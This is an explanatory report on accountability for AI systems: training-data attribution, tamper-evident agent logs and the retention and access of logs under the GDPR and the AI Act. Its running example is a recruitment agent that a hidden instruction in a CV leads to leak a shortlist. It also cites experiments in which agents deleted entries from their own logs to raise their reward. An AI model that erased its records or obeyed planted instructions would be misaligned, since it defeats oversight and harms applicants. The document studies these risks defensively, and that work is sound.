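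A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means the predictions are no better than chance. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compared four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 400 retrained models and 50 outputs.

| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the training run | 0.387 |
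| EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC | The finished model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed slopes | 0.184 |

Ilyas and Engstrom reported a similar score for MAGIC, 0.97, on Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. On a small model fine-tuned on children's stories, the mixtures that Chen and colleagues used scored 0.39 with 50 backward passes and 0.55 with 100. Tracing each of the 500 outputs separately scored 0.995.

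Accuracy also depends on how closely the formula follows the training procedure. Many methods assume a simple training rule, but most language models use AdamW, which adjusts each weight's step size according to recent steps. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this. In a related test that removes one example from one training step, the correction raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2 1B at the lowest learning rates tested. At the highest rate, the correlation for Llama was only 0.28 even with the correction, because each step moved the weights further and made the straight-line prediction less accurate.

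A high score on random groups doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked examples will make sense to an investigator. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore tested whether attribution could find the sentences from which a model learned a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They trained one model with those sentences and one without, then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training examples contained the pattern. For facts such as the capital of a country, the highest shares were 35% on one collection and 26% on Wikipedia.

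Most of the other highly ranked sentences related to the fact but did not state it. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the two names involved, such as Paris without France. These sentences may have helped the model, so they are not necessarily errors. But a reviewer looking for the page that taught BankGPT its false rule about rates could easily get a list of pages that mention mortgages without stating the rule.

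### Unstable results and weak influences

Critics of attribution object that retraining the same model can change which data an output is traced to. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to do arithmetic and scored the same blocks of text in several runs. The rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09) when the random seed, batch size or training rule changed. A publisher might therefore rank near the top in one run and near the bottom in the next.

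Ilyas and Engstrom reply that an investigation usually concerns one particular model. If the starting weights and data order are fixed, removing an example has a definite effect on that model, even if the effect would differ in another run. This reply suits the bank, which received a complaint about one version of BankGPT. It is less useful for deciding how much to pay a publisher, since a payment that depends on a random seed would be hard to defend. Averaging the scores over several runs would be fairer, but it multiplies the computation required.

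Even for a single model, the exact method has so far worked only for fairly short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues tried to trace a full run of 30,518 steps, and the numbers in the backward calculation grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, they would grow by a factor of about 10^53 over the full run, and a standard 32-bit floating-point number can hold only about 10^38. The calculation failed for 44.7% of the blocks. Limiting the growth made all the scores finite, but they reached only 0.17–0.22 in the retraining test. Windows of 100 steps on a larger model scored 0.86–0.99. For now, this makes attribution more credible for fine-tuning than for the months of training before it.

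Attribution results also vary with the choice of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports the claim they want to make. A reviewer can guard against this by choosing the method before seeing any scores and reporting the results of at least one other method.

A deeper objection is that many outputs have no important source, because they depend slightly on a huge number of examples. Results from Sindlinger and colleagues support this. Their Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the facts they studied. When they removed the sentences that named both parts of each fact, along with many that named only one, and retrained the model, it lost 261 of those facts. It could still answer the rest, perhaps by using related facts or guessing a common answer. The effect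 of one mortgage page among thousands would probably be too small to distinguish from the error in the estimate.

Attribution can still be useful for groups of examples instead of single pages. In the arithmetic experiments, some kinds of training text strongly affected the model in every run, even though the rankings of individual blocks changed. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples during a later stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. The worked examples had the same format as the test, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

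Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find the training tokens that most improved a 7-billion-parameter model's performance on questions about biosecurity. Removing the top 10% of tokens raised the model's error measure by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. A developer could use this result to filter dangerous material without knowing which single document mattered most. Adding up individual scores to estimate a group's effect becomes less accurate as the group grows, so retraining without the group is worthwhile when the developer can afford it.

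### What to store for attribution

| What the reviewer wants to know | Records needed |
|---|---|
| What the software showed the model | The prompt and retrieved passages as the model received them, and the answer with its citations |
| Which training text matches the answer | The text from every stage of training, with source addresses and a search index |
| Which examples changed the answer | The training text, the dataset version and order of batches, the code, the learning rate at each step, the training rule and its internal state, and checkpoints |

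Matching and attribution both need the training text itself, so hashes of it are not enough. Deng and colleagues point out that a log of batches and learning rates easily removes several sources of error, because the calculation can follow what actually happened in training. If the developer didn't keep the log, an investigator has to guess the batches and learning rates.

Checkpoints take the most space. Quirke and colleagues offer a version of MAGIC in which the number of stored checkpoints grows with the square root of the number of training steps, so a run of 10,000 steps needs roughly 100. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, each checkpoint holds the weights and two running averages, or about 84 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so 100 checkpoints would take about 8 terabytes. The developer could delete them after the calculation if it could recreate the run exactly.

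The bank could realistically keep all of this for its own fine-tuning and then estimate whether the call transcripts taught BankGPT the false rule. It could not trace the rule to the base model's training data, because the outside provider holds that data and the earlier checkpoints. Deletion requests also limit attribution, because once the developer has erased a page, nobody can calculate its influence on the models trained on it.

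## Detecting altered or missing log entries

The employer that runs the recruitment agent also stores its log. After the shortlist leaks, the employer may want to change the log before anyone investigates. It could:

- edit the approval entry, so that recruiter B appears to have seen both addresses
- delete the entry in which the agent saved the attacker's note
- reorder entries to hide which one led to the email
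- keep two versions, and show one to a regulator and the other to recruiter B's lawyer.

An intruder who took over the server could also alter or delete log entries, and so could the agent. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites experiments in which agents deleted entries from their own logs, sometimes unprompted, when doing so raised their reward. Cryptography can help other people detect such changes, though it cannot stop the owner of a disk from changing what is on it.

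### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The end of the recruitment log might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Recruiter B approves, on a screen showing one address | 6c1e | a41f |
| 10 | The mail agent sends the shortlist to both addresses | a41f | 07d2 |
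| 11 | The mail server confirms delivery | 07d2 | e93b |

Suppose the employer edits entry 9 to record that the screen showed both addresses. The entry's hash changes to, say, 5b80, which doesn't match the a41f in entry 10. Deleting or swapping entries also breaks the links.

The employer can repair the chain by putting 5b80 in entry 10, recalculating that entry's hash and doing the same for each later entry. A complete rewrite is detectable only if someone has stored a hash elsewhere, a limitation *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes in its own chain. The last entry is even easier to change, because no later entry contains its hash.

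Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, used a changing secret key to stop intruders from repairing the chain. In an earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the logging machine starts with a key that a trusted machine also holds. It uses the key to calculate an authentication code for each entry, then hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an intruder who breaks in after entry 11 gets the key for entry 12 but cannot forge codes for the first 11 entries. The trusted machine can derive every key from the first and check every code. This does not protect the log from the employer if the employer also runs the trusted machine.

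An intruder can also alter an entry before the logging machine has calculated its code. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a logger that calculates the code inside the core of the operating system as soon as an event occurs. Nitro also encrypts the codes it saves, because otherwise an intruder could delete the newest entries and restore an older code, as if the log had ended there. Under heavy load, Nitro lost almost none of its entries, while the other loggers tested lost 31–98% of theirs.

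Developers can use the same technique to record changes to a model. In *AuditableLLM*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) chained a log of the updates made during fine-tuning. This added 3.4 milliseconds per step and slowed training by 5.7%. They assume that the operator follows the logging procedure, so their results don't show what would happen if a developer rewrote the chain.

### Merkle trees

To check one entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to follow the links from that entry to a hash they already trust. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) estimated that this could take 800 megabytes for a log with 80 million events. Their system needed only 3 kilobytes because it stored the log as a Merkle tree.

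Suppose a log has eight entries. Software hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then hashes these in pairs, so that h1 and h2 give h12, h3 and h4 give h34, and so on. It then hashes h12 with h34 to get h1234, and h56 with h78 to get h5678. Hashing those two together gives the root, a single value that depends on every entry.

An auditor who has the root wants to check entry 3. The operator sends the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor then calculates:

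1. h3 from entry 3
2. h34 from h3 and h4
3. h1234 from h12 and h34
4. the root from h1234 and h5678.

If the result matches the root the auditor already had, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the operator sent it. The three hashes take 96 bytes, and the auditor doesn't have to see the other seven entries. Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Six hashes are enough for 64 entries and seven for 128, so a log of 100 entries needs seven, or 224 bytes.

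A Merkle tree can also show that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday, so its root was h1234. To show that today's eight-entry log begins with the same four, the operator sends h5678. The auditor hashes yesterday's root with h5678 and checks that the result is today's root.

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) applies both kinds of proof to web certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity. An authority sometimes issues a certificate to the wrong person, so the system puts certificates in public logs where website owners can look for ones they never requested. When someone submits a certificate, the log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. If the certificate isn't in the log by then, the timestamp is evidence that the operator broke the promise.

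### Forked histories and anchoring

A hash chain or Merkle tree cannot stop the employer from keeping two logs. Suppose the employer copies the log after entry 8 and writes a different approval entry in the copy. Both versions have valid chains and trees, so the regulator and the lawyer could each check one without finding anything wrong. They would discover the difference only by comparing roots. Crosby and Wallach therefore require anyone who adds an entry to pass the new root to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is honest.

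Anchoring means that the operator regularly publishes the latest root in a place where the operator cannot change it later, so everyone can compare against the same root. If the employer anchored the true log on Tuesday evening, any version with a different approval entry would give a different root. Entries written since the last anchoring are not protected, so an operator that anchors once a day could still rewrite that day's log before anchoring it.

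### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchoring. Each event has eight fields. The invented entries below describe the email that leaked the shortlist.

| Field | Entry for the leaked shortlist |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposed an email to two addresses |
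| Policy evaluation | Rule set 12 allowed it |
| Human approval | Recruiter B approved at 15:22, on a screen showing one address |
| Execution | The exact command that the email tool received |
| Effects | The mail server accepted both copies |
| Context provenance | Note 9, with its hash, used in the live system |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program and its email tool |
| Delegation provenance | The recruitment agent passed on the task, with permission to send one email |

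The recorder leaves out reasoning traces, partly because of privacy and providers' terms. It stores the full content of each event, called the payload, separately from a small record containing the payload's hash. The chain and trees use only these records, so an auditor can check them without reading anyone's CV. The operator can also encrypt each payload with its own key.

The recorder groups events into epochs, for example of 100 events, and builds a Merkle tree for each. It then combines the tree's root, M, with the result for the previous epoch:

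R(t) = hash of M(t) and R(t − 1).

The operator publishes this 32-byte value and a link to the previous one on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers copy and extend so that no single party can rewrite it. If the operator later removes a whole epoch, the next epoch's link no longer matches the epoch before it.

The researchers tested the recorder mainly on an artificial workload of up to 10,000 tool calls, about 15% of which ran concurrently. They started with a plain text log and added one layer at a time. To test detection, they tampered with the log at ten positions, including the last two entries.

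| Configuration | Median time per event (microseconds) | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions caught | Reordering caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight fields in a compact format | 6.0 | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With anchoring | 47.6 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

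The chain missed changes to the last entry, which accounts for the 90%. The Merkle trees caught those changes because the recorder had already sealed the final epoch. In practice, a log may stop partway through an epoch, leaving up to 99 entries outside any tree.

Tampering was easier to detect in these tests than it would be in the employer's case. The chain could reveal changes in the middle of the log only if the attacker had not recomputed the later hashes. An operator with full control could recompute them and rebuild the trees, so only the configuration with anchoring would protect recruiter B.

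The full recorder adds about 27 microseconds per event compared with the plain log. The paper's abstract gives the added time as about 48 microseconds, but that is roughly the total time per event. About one event in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds because the recorder has to seal the epoch and sign the transaction. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest doing the anchoring in the background. When they replayed 38 events from five runs of a real coding agent, the full recorder added about 14 microseconds per event.

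Anchoring costs depend on the epoch size and the blockchain. The researchers measured the computation used by 100 transactions on a test network, then estimated prices on Ethereum and on a cheaper network built on top of it. The figures below are for 100,000 events, at one event per second.

| Events per epoch | Longest unanchored period | Ethereum | Cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
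| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The recorder's labelled fields also made searches more precise. Searching the plain log for a particular guardrail check returned 79 matches, and searching it for a delegated action returned 13. In each case, only one match was correct. Searching the labelled fields returned only the correct entry both times. The compact format alone was enough for this improvement, without the hash chain or anchoring. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that they planted the failures and wrote the queries themselves, and that a mature logging product would have been a tougher comparison than a plain text log.

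### Choosing an anchor

| Anchor | Whom the reader has to trust | How an operator might still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Signed file of hashes | Whoever holds the signing key | Sign two versions, if it holds the key |
| Timestamping service | The service, to give honest dates | Get timestamps for two versions and show only one |
| Transparency log, as used for web certificates | The log's operator, unless readers compare roots | Persuade the log's operator to show different readers different roots |
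| Public blockchain | The network, to keep running and resist rewriting | Anchor a second version from another account |

If the employer runs the log and holds the signing key, recruiter B's lawyer still has to trust the employer. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about append-only logs that stay under the operator's control. Using several outside parties reduces the risk. A 2026 draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, notes that certificate policies often require signed timestamps from two or more logs.

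Using several logs also helps when one operator withholds entries. *Notarized Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that holds twenty matching receipts but returns only ten. Each of the ten passes its Merkle proof, and the reader cannot tell that the others exist. If the agent's software had sent every receipt to several independent logs, all of the operators would have to withhold the same receipts to keep them from the reader.

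Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain suits disputes between organisations because they don't have to agree on an intermediary beforehand. The organisations still need to know which account belongs to the recorder, and the operator has to publish that separately. If the employer named its account only after the leak, it could choose between two anchored histories. It could also delay anchoring until it knew whether anything had gone wrong, so somebody has to watch for missed anchors.

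Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for most internal reviews, with no need for a blockchain. They say that a transparency log or timestamping service may also be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain when both sides have already agreed on an auditor. For example, the bank and its model provider could name a timestamping service in their contract.

### When an entry counts as saved

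An operating system often keeps new data in memory briefly before writing it to disk. If the power fails before then, the log loses the entry, although the AI agent may already have acted. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a program that checks each AI request against a policy, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt shows whether the program waited for the disk to confirm that it had saved the entry.

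Waiting for the disk took most of the time. In a test with four parallel workers, the median time was 0.14 milliseconds without the disk wait and 16 milliseconds with it. Throughput fell from about 27,000 requests per second to about 240. Adding workers did not help, because the program saves entries one at a time to preserve their order. With eight workers, the median rose to 32 milliseconds.

A recruitment agent can easily wait 16 milliseconds for a log entry to be saved before sending an email. A service that handles thousands of requests per second could wait only for consequential actions and risk losing other entries. The software should save the intended action before the agent carries it out. If it then crashes, the log shows the intended action, and an investigator can check the mail server to see whether the message went out. If the agent sends the email first, a crash can leave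 no entry.

Whoever made the request can keep the receipt and later demand the matching entry with its Merkle proof, so the receipt is most useful if someone other than the operator holds it. But Beshane notes that the signer could still fork the history, and an operator could restore an older valid copy of the whole log.

### Actions that never reached the log

A log can pass all of these checks and still be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed and chained log lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

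The paper also proves that better signatures cannot solve this problem. The agent might send only three approved emails, or it might also send a fourth without approval and leave it out of the log. The log, its signatures and its anchored hashes would be identical in both cases, so nobody could tell from these alone which happened. Confirming the firm's claim requires evidence from someone else that would reveal any fourth email.

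Agents rarely come with such evidence. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 frameworks for running agents and found that each framework's own software was the only writer of its record. They added a hash chain to one framework, aider, then made aider omit the model's reply from the record in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

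Ordinary software faults can also leave gaps in logs. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model's reply contains several, the software rejects it and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model, although those logs looked complete.

Comparing a log with a second record is a more reliable way to detect alterations than reading the log carefully. When Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records, the AI reader with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of them, and a majority of human readers flagged 37%. The researchers also recorded the messages between the agent's software and the model in a separate log, kept outside that software. Comparing the two logs caught 64 of 66 alterations in a later set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

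A separate logging program can only record actions that pass through it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes one that signs every action for which an agent needs a credential, such as a request to an online service. Each service receives the current hash of the program's log, so outsiders hold copies of the hash. The program also sends a signed signal at regular intervals, so if an administrator stops the program, the missing signals are evidence of the gap. An agent can still edit a local file without a credential, and the only record of that edit comes from the agent's own software.

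If a trusted counter numbers every action, missing numbers show how many entries are absent. Without a counter, Theodoro estimates how many are missing by comparing several incomplete records, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose an agent's activity logs contain 80 actions, and the final state of its files and outgoing mail shows 60. If 48 actions appear in both, the logs recorded 48 of the 60, or 80%. If they recorded the same share of all actions, the total is 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100. The two records together contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different actions, so about eight are missing from both.

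Theodoro tested this by shutting down and restarting the software that carries log entries, which left an average of 6.8% of actions missing from all records. The estimated range contained the true total in 269 of 277 valid runs. Another 23 runs had technical problems, many of them when the laptop slept or ran low on battery, and counting those as failures gives 269 of 300. Ranges estimated from the activity logs without the final state contained the true total in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had affected both logs.

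The method can also fail without warning. It assumes that the actions missing from the logs are as visible in the final state as the logged ones. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose 20% more of the actions that the final state could not show. The range then contained the true total only 19% of the time, though it was almost as narrow as before. An employer that chose which actions to hide could easily break this assumption, and the live test did not include deliberate deletion. Even a correct estimate does not identify the missing actions.

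### False entries and lost payloads

An entry can also be false from the start. If the employer changes the software so that every approval entry records that the screen showed all the addresses, the recorder will chain, sign and anchor the false entries like any others. Schneier and Kelsey accept that no security measure can protect entries written after an intruder takes control. Sending entries to another machine every minute would protect the earlier ones, but the new ones could still be false. The mail server's records could show that an entry about delivery is false, but they don't include what recruiter B saw on the screen.

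An anchor also cannot restore a lost payload. If the employer deletes its copy of the CV, an investigator would need another copy, perhaps from the applicant or an outside auditor's backup, and could use the hash to check that it was the same file.

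## Deciding who may read records and how long to keep them

An outside copy of the recruitment agent's payloads would guard against deletion but would put the applicants' CVs in one more place where someone could steal them. Detailed logs often create this risk, because explaining what a system did can mean storing somebody's questions, documents or medical history. A log's designers therefore have to decide how long to keep each kind of entry and who may open it.

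### At least six months, but no longer than necessary

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Articles 19 and 26(6) will require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A bank whose assistant runs on the provider's servers may control very little of the log, so its contract should guarantee access to the rest.

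Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, an organisation may hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and may not keep that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires (storage limitation). People can also ask an organisation to erase their data.

The right to erasure has exceptions for data that EU or national law requires an organisation to keep, and for data needed for legal claims. An employer could therefore refuse to erase a two-month-old log entry that it is required to keep. But Article 12 of the AI Act does not specify what a CV-screening log must contain, so an employer that stored a full copy of every CV would have to justify those copies separately.

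Six months may be too short, because a customer who chose an adjustable mortgage on BankGPT's advice might not see the rate rise for five years. But keeping every conversation that long would mean storing the financial details of thousands of people who never complain. According to VDE's summary of the draft logging standard, only logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes belong in long-term storage. The bank could keep all conversations for six months and, after that, only those that led to a mortgage application.

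### Proposed changes to the GDPR

These GDPR rules have not changed yet, although the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that under the Commission's version, data that someone could use to identify an individual would not necessarily count as personal. An auditor holding a log with codes instead of names might then have argued that the GDPR did not cover it. The Council, which represents the member states, kept the existing definition in its position of 21 October 2026 and added wording on pseudonyms. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

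Other parts of the package could also affect logs. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission's proposal would let organisations refuse, delay or charge for requests to see personal data if they consider the requests abusive or excessive. The privacy group noyb argues that the Council's text would let companies use almost any personal data they hold, including old chats, for AI. White describes the Council's changes as clarifications with safeguards. If noyb is right, a company could train models on logs it had kept for investigations, which would strengthen the case for deleting them early.

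### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. OpenAI had told ChatGPT users that it would permanently erase deleted chats within 30 days, unless it had legal or security reasons to keep them. The news organisations argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete the evidence.

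At a hearing in January 2025, the court refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything. It asked instead whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats of users who wanted them deleted, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Output Preservation 'Unprecedented' Privacy Violation*. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". She noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would keep such data without a court order.

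*New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025), by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that the order covered even data that users had asked OpenAI to delete or had a statutory right to erase. If someone deleted a chat in June, it would have disappeared from their account, but OpenAI would have kept a copy.

OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers as exempt from the order, along with businesses whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their prompts and answers. A court cannot order a company to preserve data it never stored, but those businesses would also have no copy at OpenAI to consult after an incident, so they would need their own logs.

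OpenAI objected that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users. When asked whether the order broke the GDPR, the company said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards. The GDPR's exception for legal duties covers duties under EU and member state law, so a US order would not qualify, though the exception for legal claims might apply. *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users' deleted chats*, a news report, says the court rejected users' attempts to intervene because they were not parties to the case.

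In October 2025, Wang approved an agreement that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to keep preserving the output of certain agreed accounts. OpenAI says the stored data dates from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team can access it.

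The two sides also fought over how many of OpenAI's logs the news organisations could see. OpenAI offered to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs, but Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards: the sample was far smaller than the tens of billions of logs available, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order would restrict the use of the data. Conversations that did not involve the plaintiffs' articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

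In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predate its filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The news organisations have also asked for sanctions. They accuse OpenAI of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their content, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports.

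PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million conversations. At that rate, about one in 833,000, a sample of 20,000 conversations would have had only about a 2.4% chance of containing even one copy, so the investigators needed a large sample to measure how often copying occurs. By the same count, more than 19.9 million of the conversations contained no verbatim copy. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that the court had not ruled on the dispute by 2 November.

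In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger argues that a company that cared about privacy would not have collected so much data. That is a good reason to set short retention periods before a dispute begins, although nobody could have counted the copies if OpenAI had kept no conversations.

### Removing content, names or access

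An operator can delete the content of an old entry and keep its metadata and hash. The Agent Flight Recorder stores the content separately from the other two, so deleting it does not break the hash chain. An investigator could still see that the recruitment agent used its email tool at 15:22 on Tuesday.

Hashing protects short content less than it seems to. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so anyone could hash them all and find the one that matches a hashed date of birth. Adding a long random number before hashing prevents this, provided the operator deletes the number along with the content. Metadata can also reveal private information. If a log shows that an employee opened the company's counselling assistant every night for a month, a manager can guess a lot without reading the conversations.

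Operators can pseudonymise records by replacing names with codes and storing the list that links them separately. The GDPR still treats such data as personal if someone can reconnect the codes to people. A permanent code lets an investigator follow one recruiter's decisions for a year, but a curious manager could do the same. Changing the codes each month makes this harder for both. Replacing names also leaves identifying details in the text, such as a user's remark that they are the only dentist in a named village.

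With tiered access, most readers see only part of an entry. For the email that leaked the shortlist, the levels might be:

| Level | What the reader sees | Typical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | The agent sent an email at 15:22 after one approval | Engineer looking for faults |
| Coded entry | Recruiter 7 approved it on a screen showing one of two addresses | Compliance officer |
| Full content | The names, both addresses, the shortlist and the CV with the hidden instruction | Investigator with permission for this incident |

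Under the draft logging standard, each organisation's governance rules determine who can read, write or delete logs. Outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. The operator should also log every time someone opens full content, because otherwise nobody would know if an employee were browsing the CVs.

### Opening three events out of a thousand

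Encryption can enforce these limits more firmly than a permission setting. The Flight Recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues describe can encrypt each payload with its own key. It makes the keys with HKDF, a standard function that turns a secret and a label into a new key. The same secret and label always give the same key, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the key to the secret.

1. The operator creates one master secret.
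2. For each epoch, or batch of events, the recorder calculates epoch key = HKDF(master secret, epoch identifier).
3. For each event in the epoch, it calculates event key = HKDF(epoch key, event identifier).
4. It encrypts the payload with the event key and stores the result.

Suppose an agent has logged 1,000 events in epochs of 100, and an auditor wants to read events 310, 311 and 742. The operator sends the keys for those three events, along with their encrypted payloads, records and Merkle proofs. The auditor decrypts each payload, checks that its hash matches the one in the record, and uses the proof to check the record against the anchored value.

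Events 310 and 311 belong to the same epoch, but their keys do not reveal the epoch key. The auditor therefore cannot read the other 997 payloads but can still verify their records.

If a court compels the operator to hand over the epoch key for events 301 to 400, all 100 payloads become readable. The event identifiers are not secret, so anyone with the epoch key can repeat step 3 for each event. The master secret would open all 1,000 payloads. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say the scheme allows selective disclosure in a cooperative audit but not when full disclosure is compelled.

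An operator could avoid this weakness by giving every event an unrelated random key, so that no single epoch key would open a hundred events. A million 32-byte keys would take only 32 megabytes. A court could still demand all the keys.

### Whether destroying a key counts as erasure

Destroying a key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including hard-to-find copies in old backups. But in the Flight Recorder's scheme, deleting the key for event 310 doesn't make its record unreadable, because the operator can recalculate that key from the epoch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator has to destroy or replace the epoch key material. The operator also has to destroy the master secret, because the epoch key is derived from it.

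To erase only event 310, the operator would first have to save the other 99 event keys from that event's epoch and the nine other epoch keys. It could then destroy the epoch key and the master secret. If each event had an unrelated random key, the operator would need to destroy only the key for event 310.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether this satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, on how long the operator keeps data, and on whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. It could count as erasure because nobody can read the content any more. However, the encrypted text still exists, a forgotten copy of the key would make it readable again, and the person who asked for erasure cannot check that every copy has gone.

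It would be safer to delete the encrypted payload wherever the operator can reach it and rely on destroying the key only for backups. The operator also needs a way to pause scheduled deletions, because under an order like the one in the ChatGPT case, destroying a key could amount to destroying evidence.

### Who should have access

The operator's engineers need recent logs to stop faults and attacks, and they cannot wait for a lawyer's approval while an agent is leaking data. They have much less reason to read full conversations from last year, and the operator may be tempted to use old logs for training. OpenAI lets only a small team access the chats it set aside, and only to meet legal obligations. The same rule would suit most old logs.

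A deployer such as the employer knows what its recruiters were supposed to do, and the AI Act requires it to monitor the system. But the deployer may also be the party under investigation, and the log records its staff's work in detail. A rejected applicant could use the timestamps to show that a review took four seconds, and a manager could use them to time every decision and break. Recruiters who knew this might slow down for appearance's sake without reading any more carefully.

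The employer could give managers figures for whole teams and open an individual's entries only after a complaint or a clear warning sign, such as hundreds of approvals within seconds. It should agree these rules with staff representatives and keep the entries out of routine performance reviews. Team averages could hide one careless recruiter, so the warning signs have to come from individual data, even if managers don't normally see it.

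Workers themselves also need access to records. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers used GDPR access requests to defend their employment rights. The article also describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's amendments would weaken workers' data rights.

Regulators can demand logs from an unwilling company and usually have no commercial stake in the result. The AI Act lets competent authorities obtain a high-risk system's logs from its provider by making a reasoned request. Continuous access would be harder to defend, because it would let the state read what people ask chatbots. Requests that name the incident, the system and the dates reduce that danger, though regulators who rely on them could miss a pattern that spans many companies.

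An outside auditor can bring expertise that a regulator lacks, but often works for the company under examination. If that company chooses which three events to decrypt, it can choose harmless ones. The auditor should therefore see the metadata for all 1,000 events, then choose which three to decrypt.

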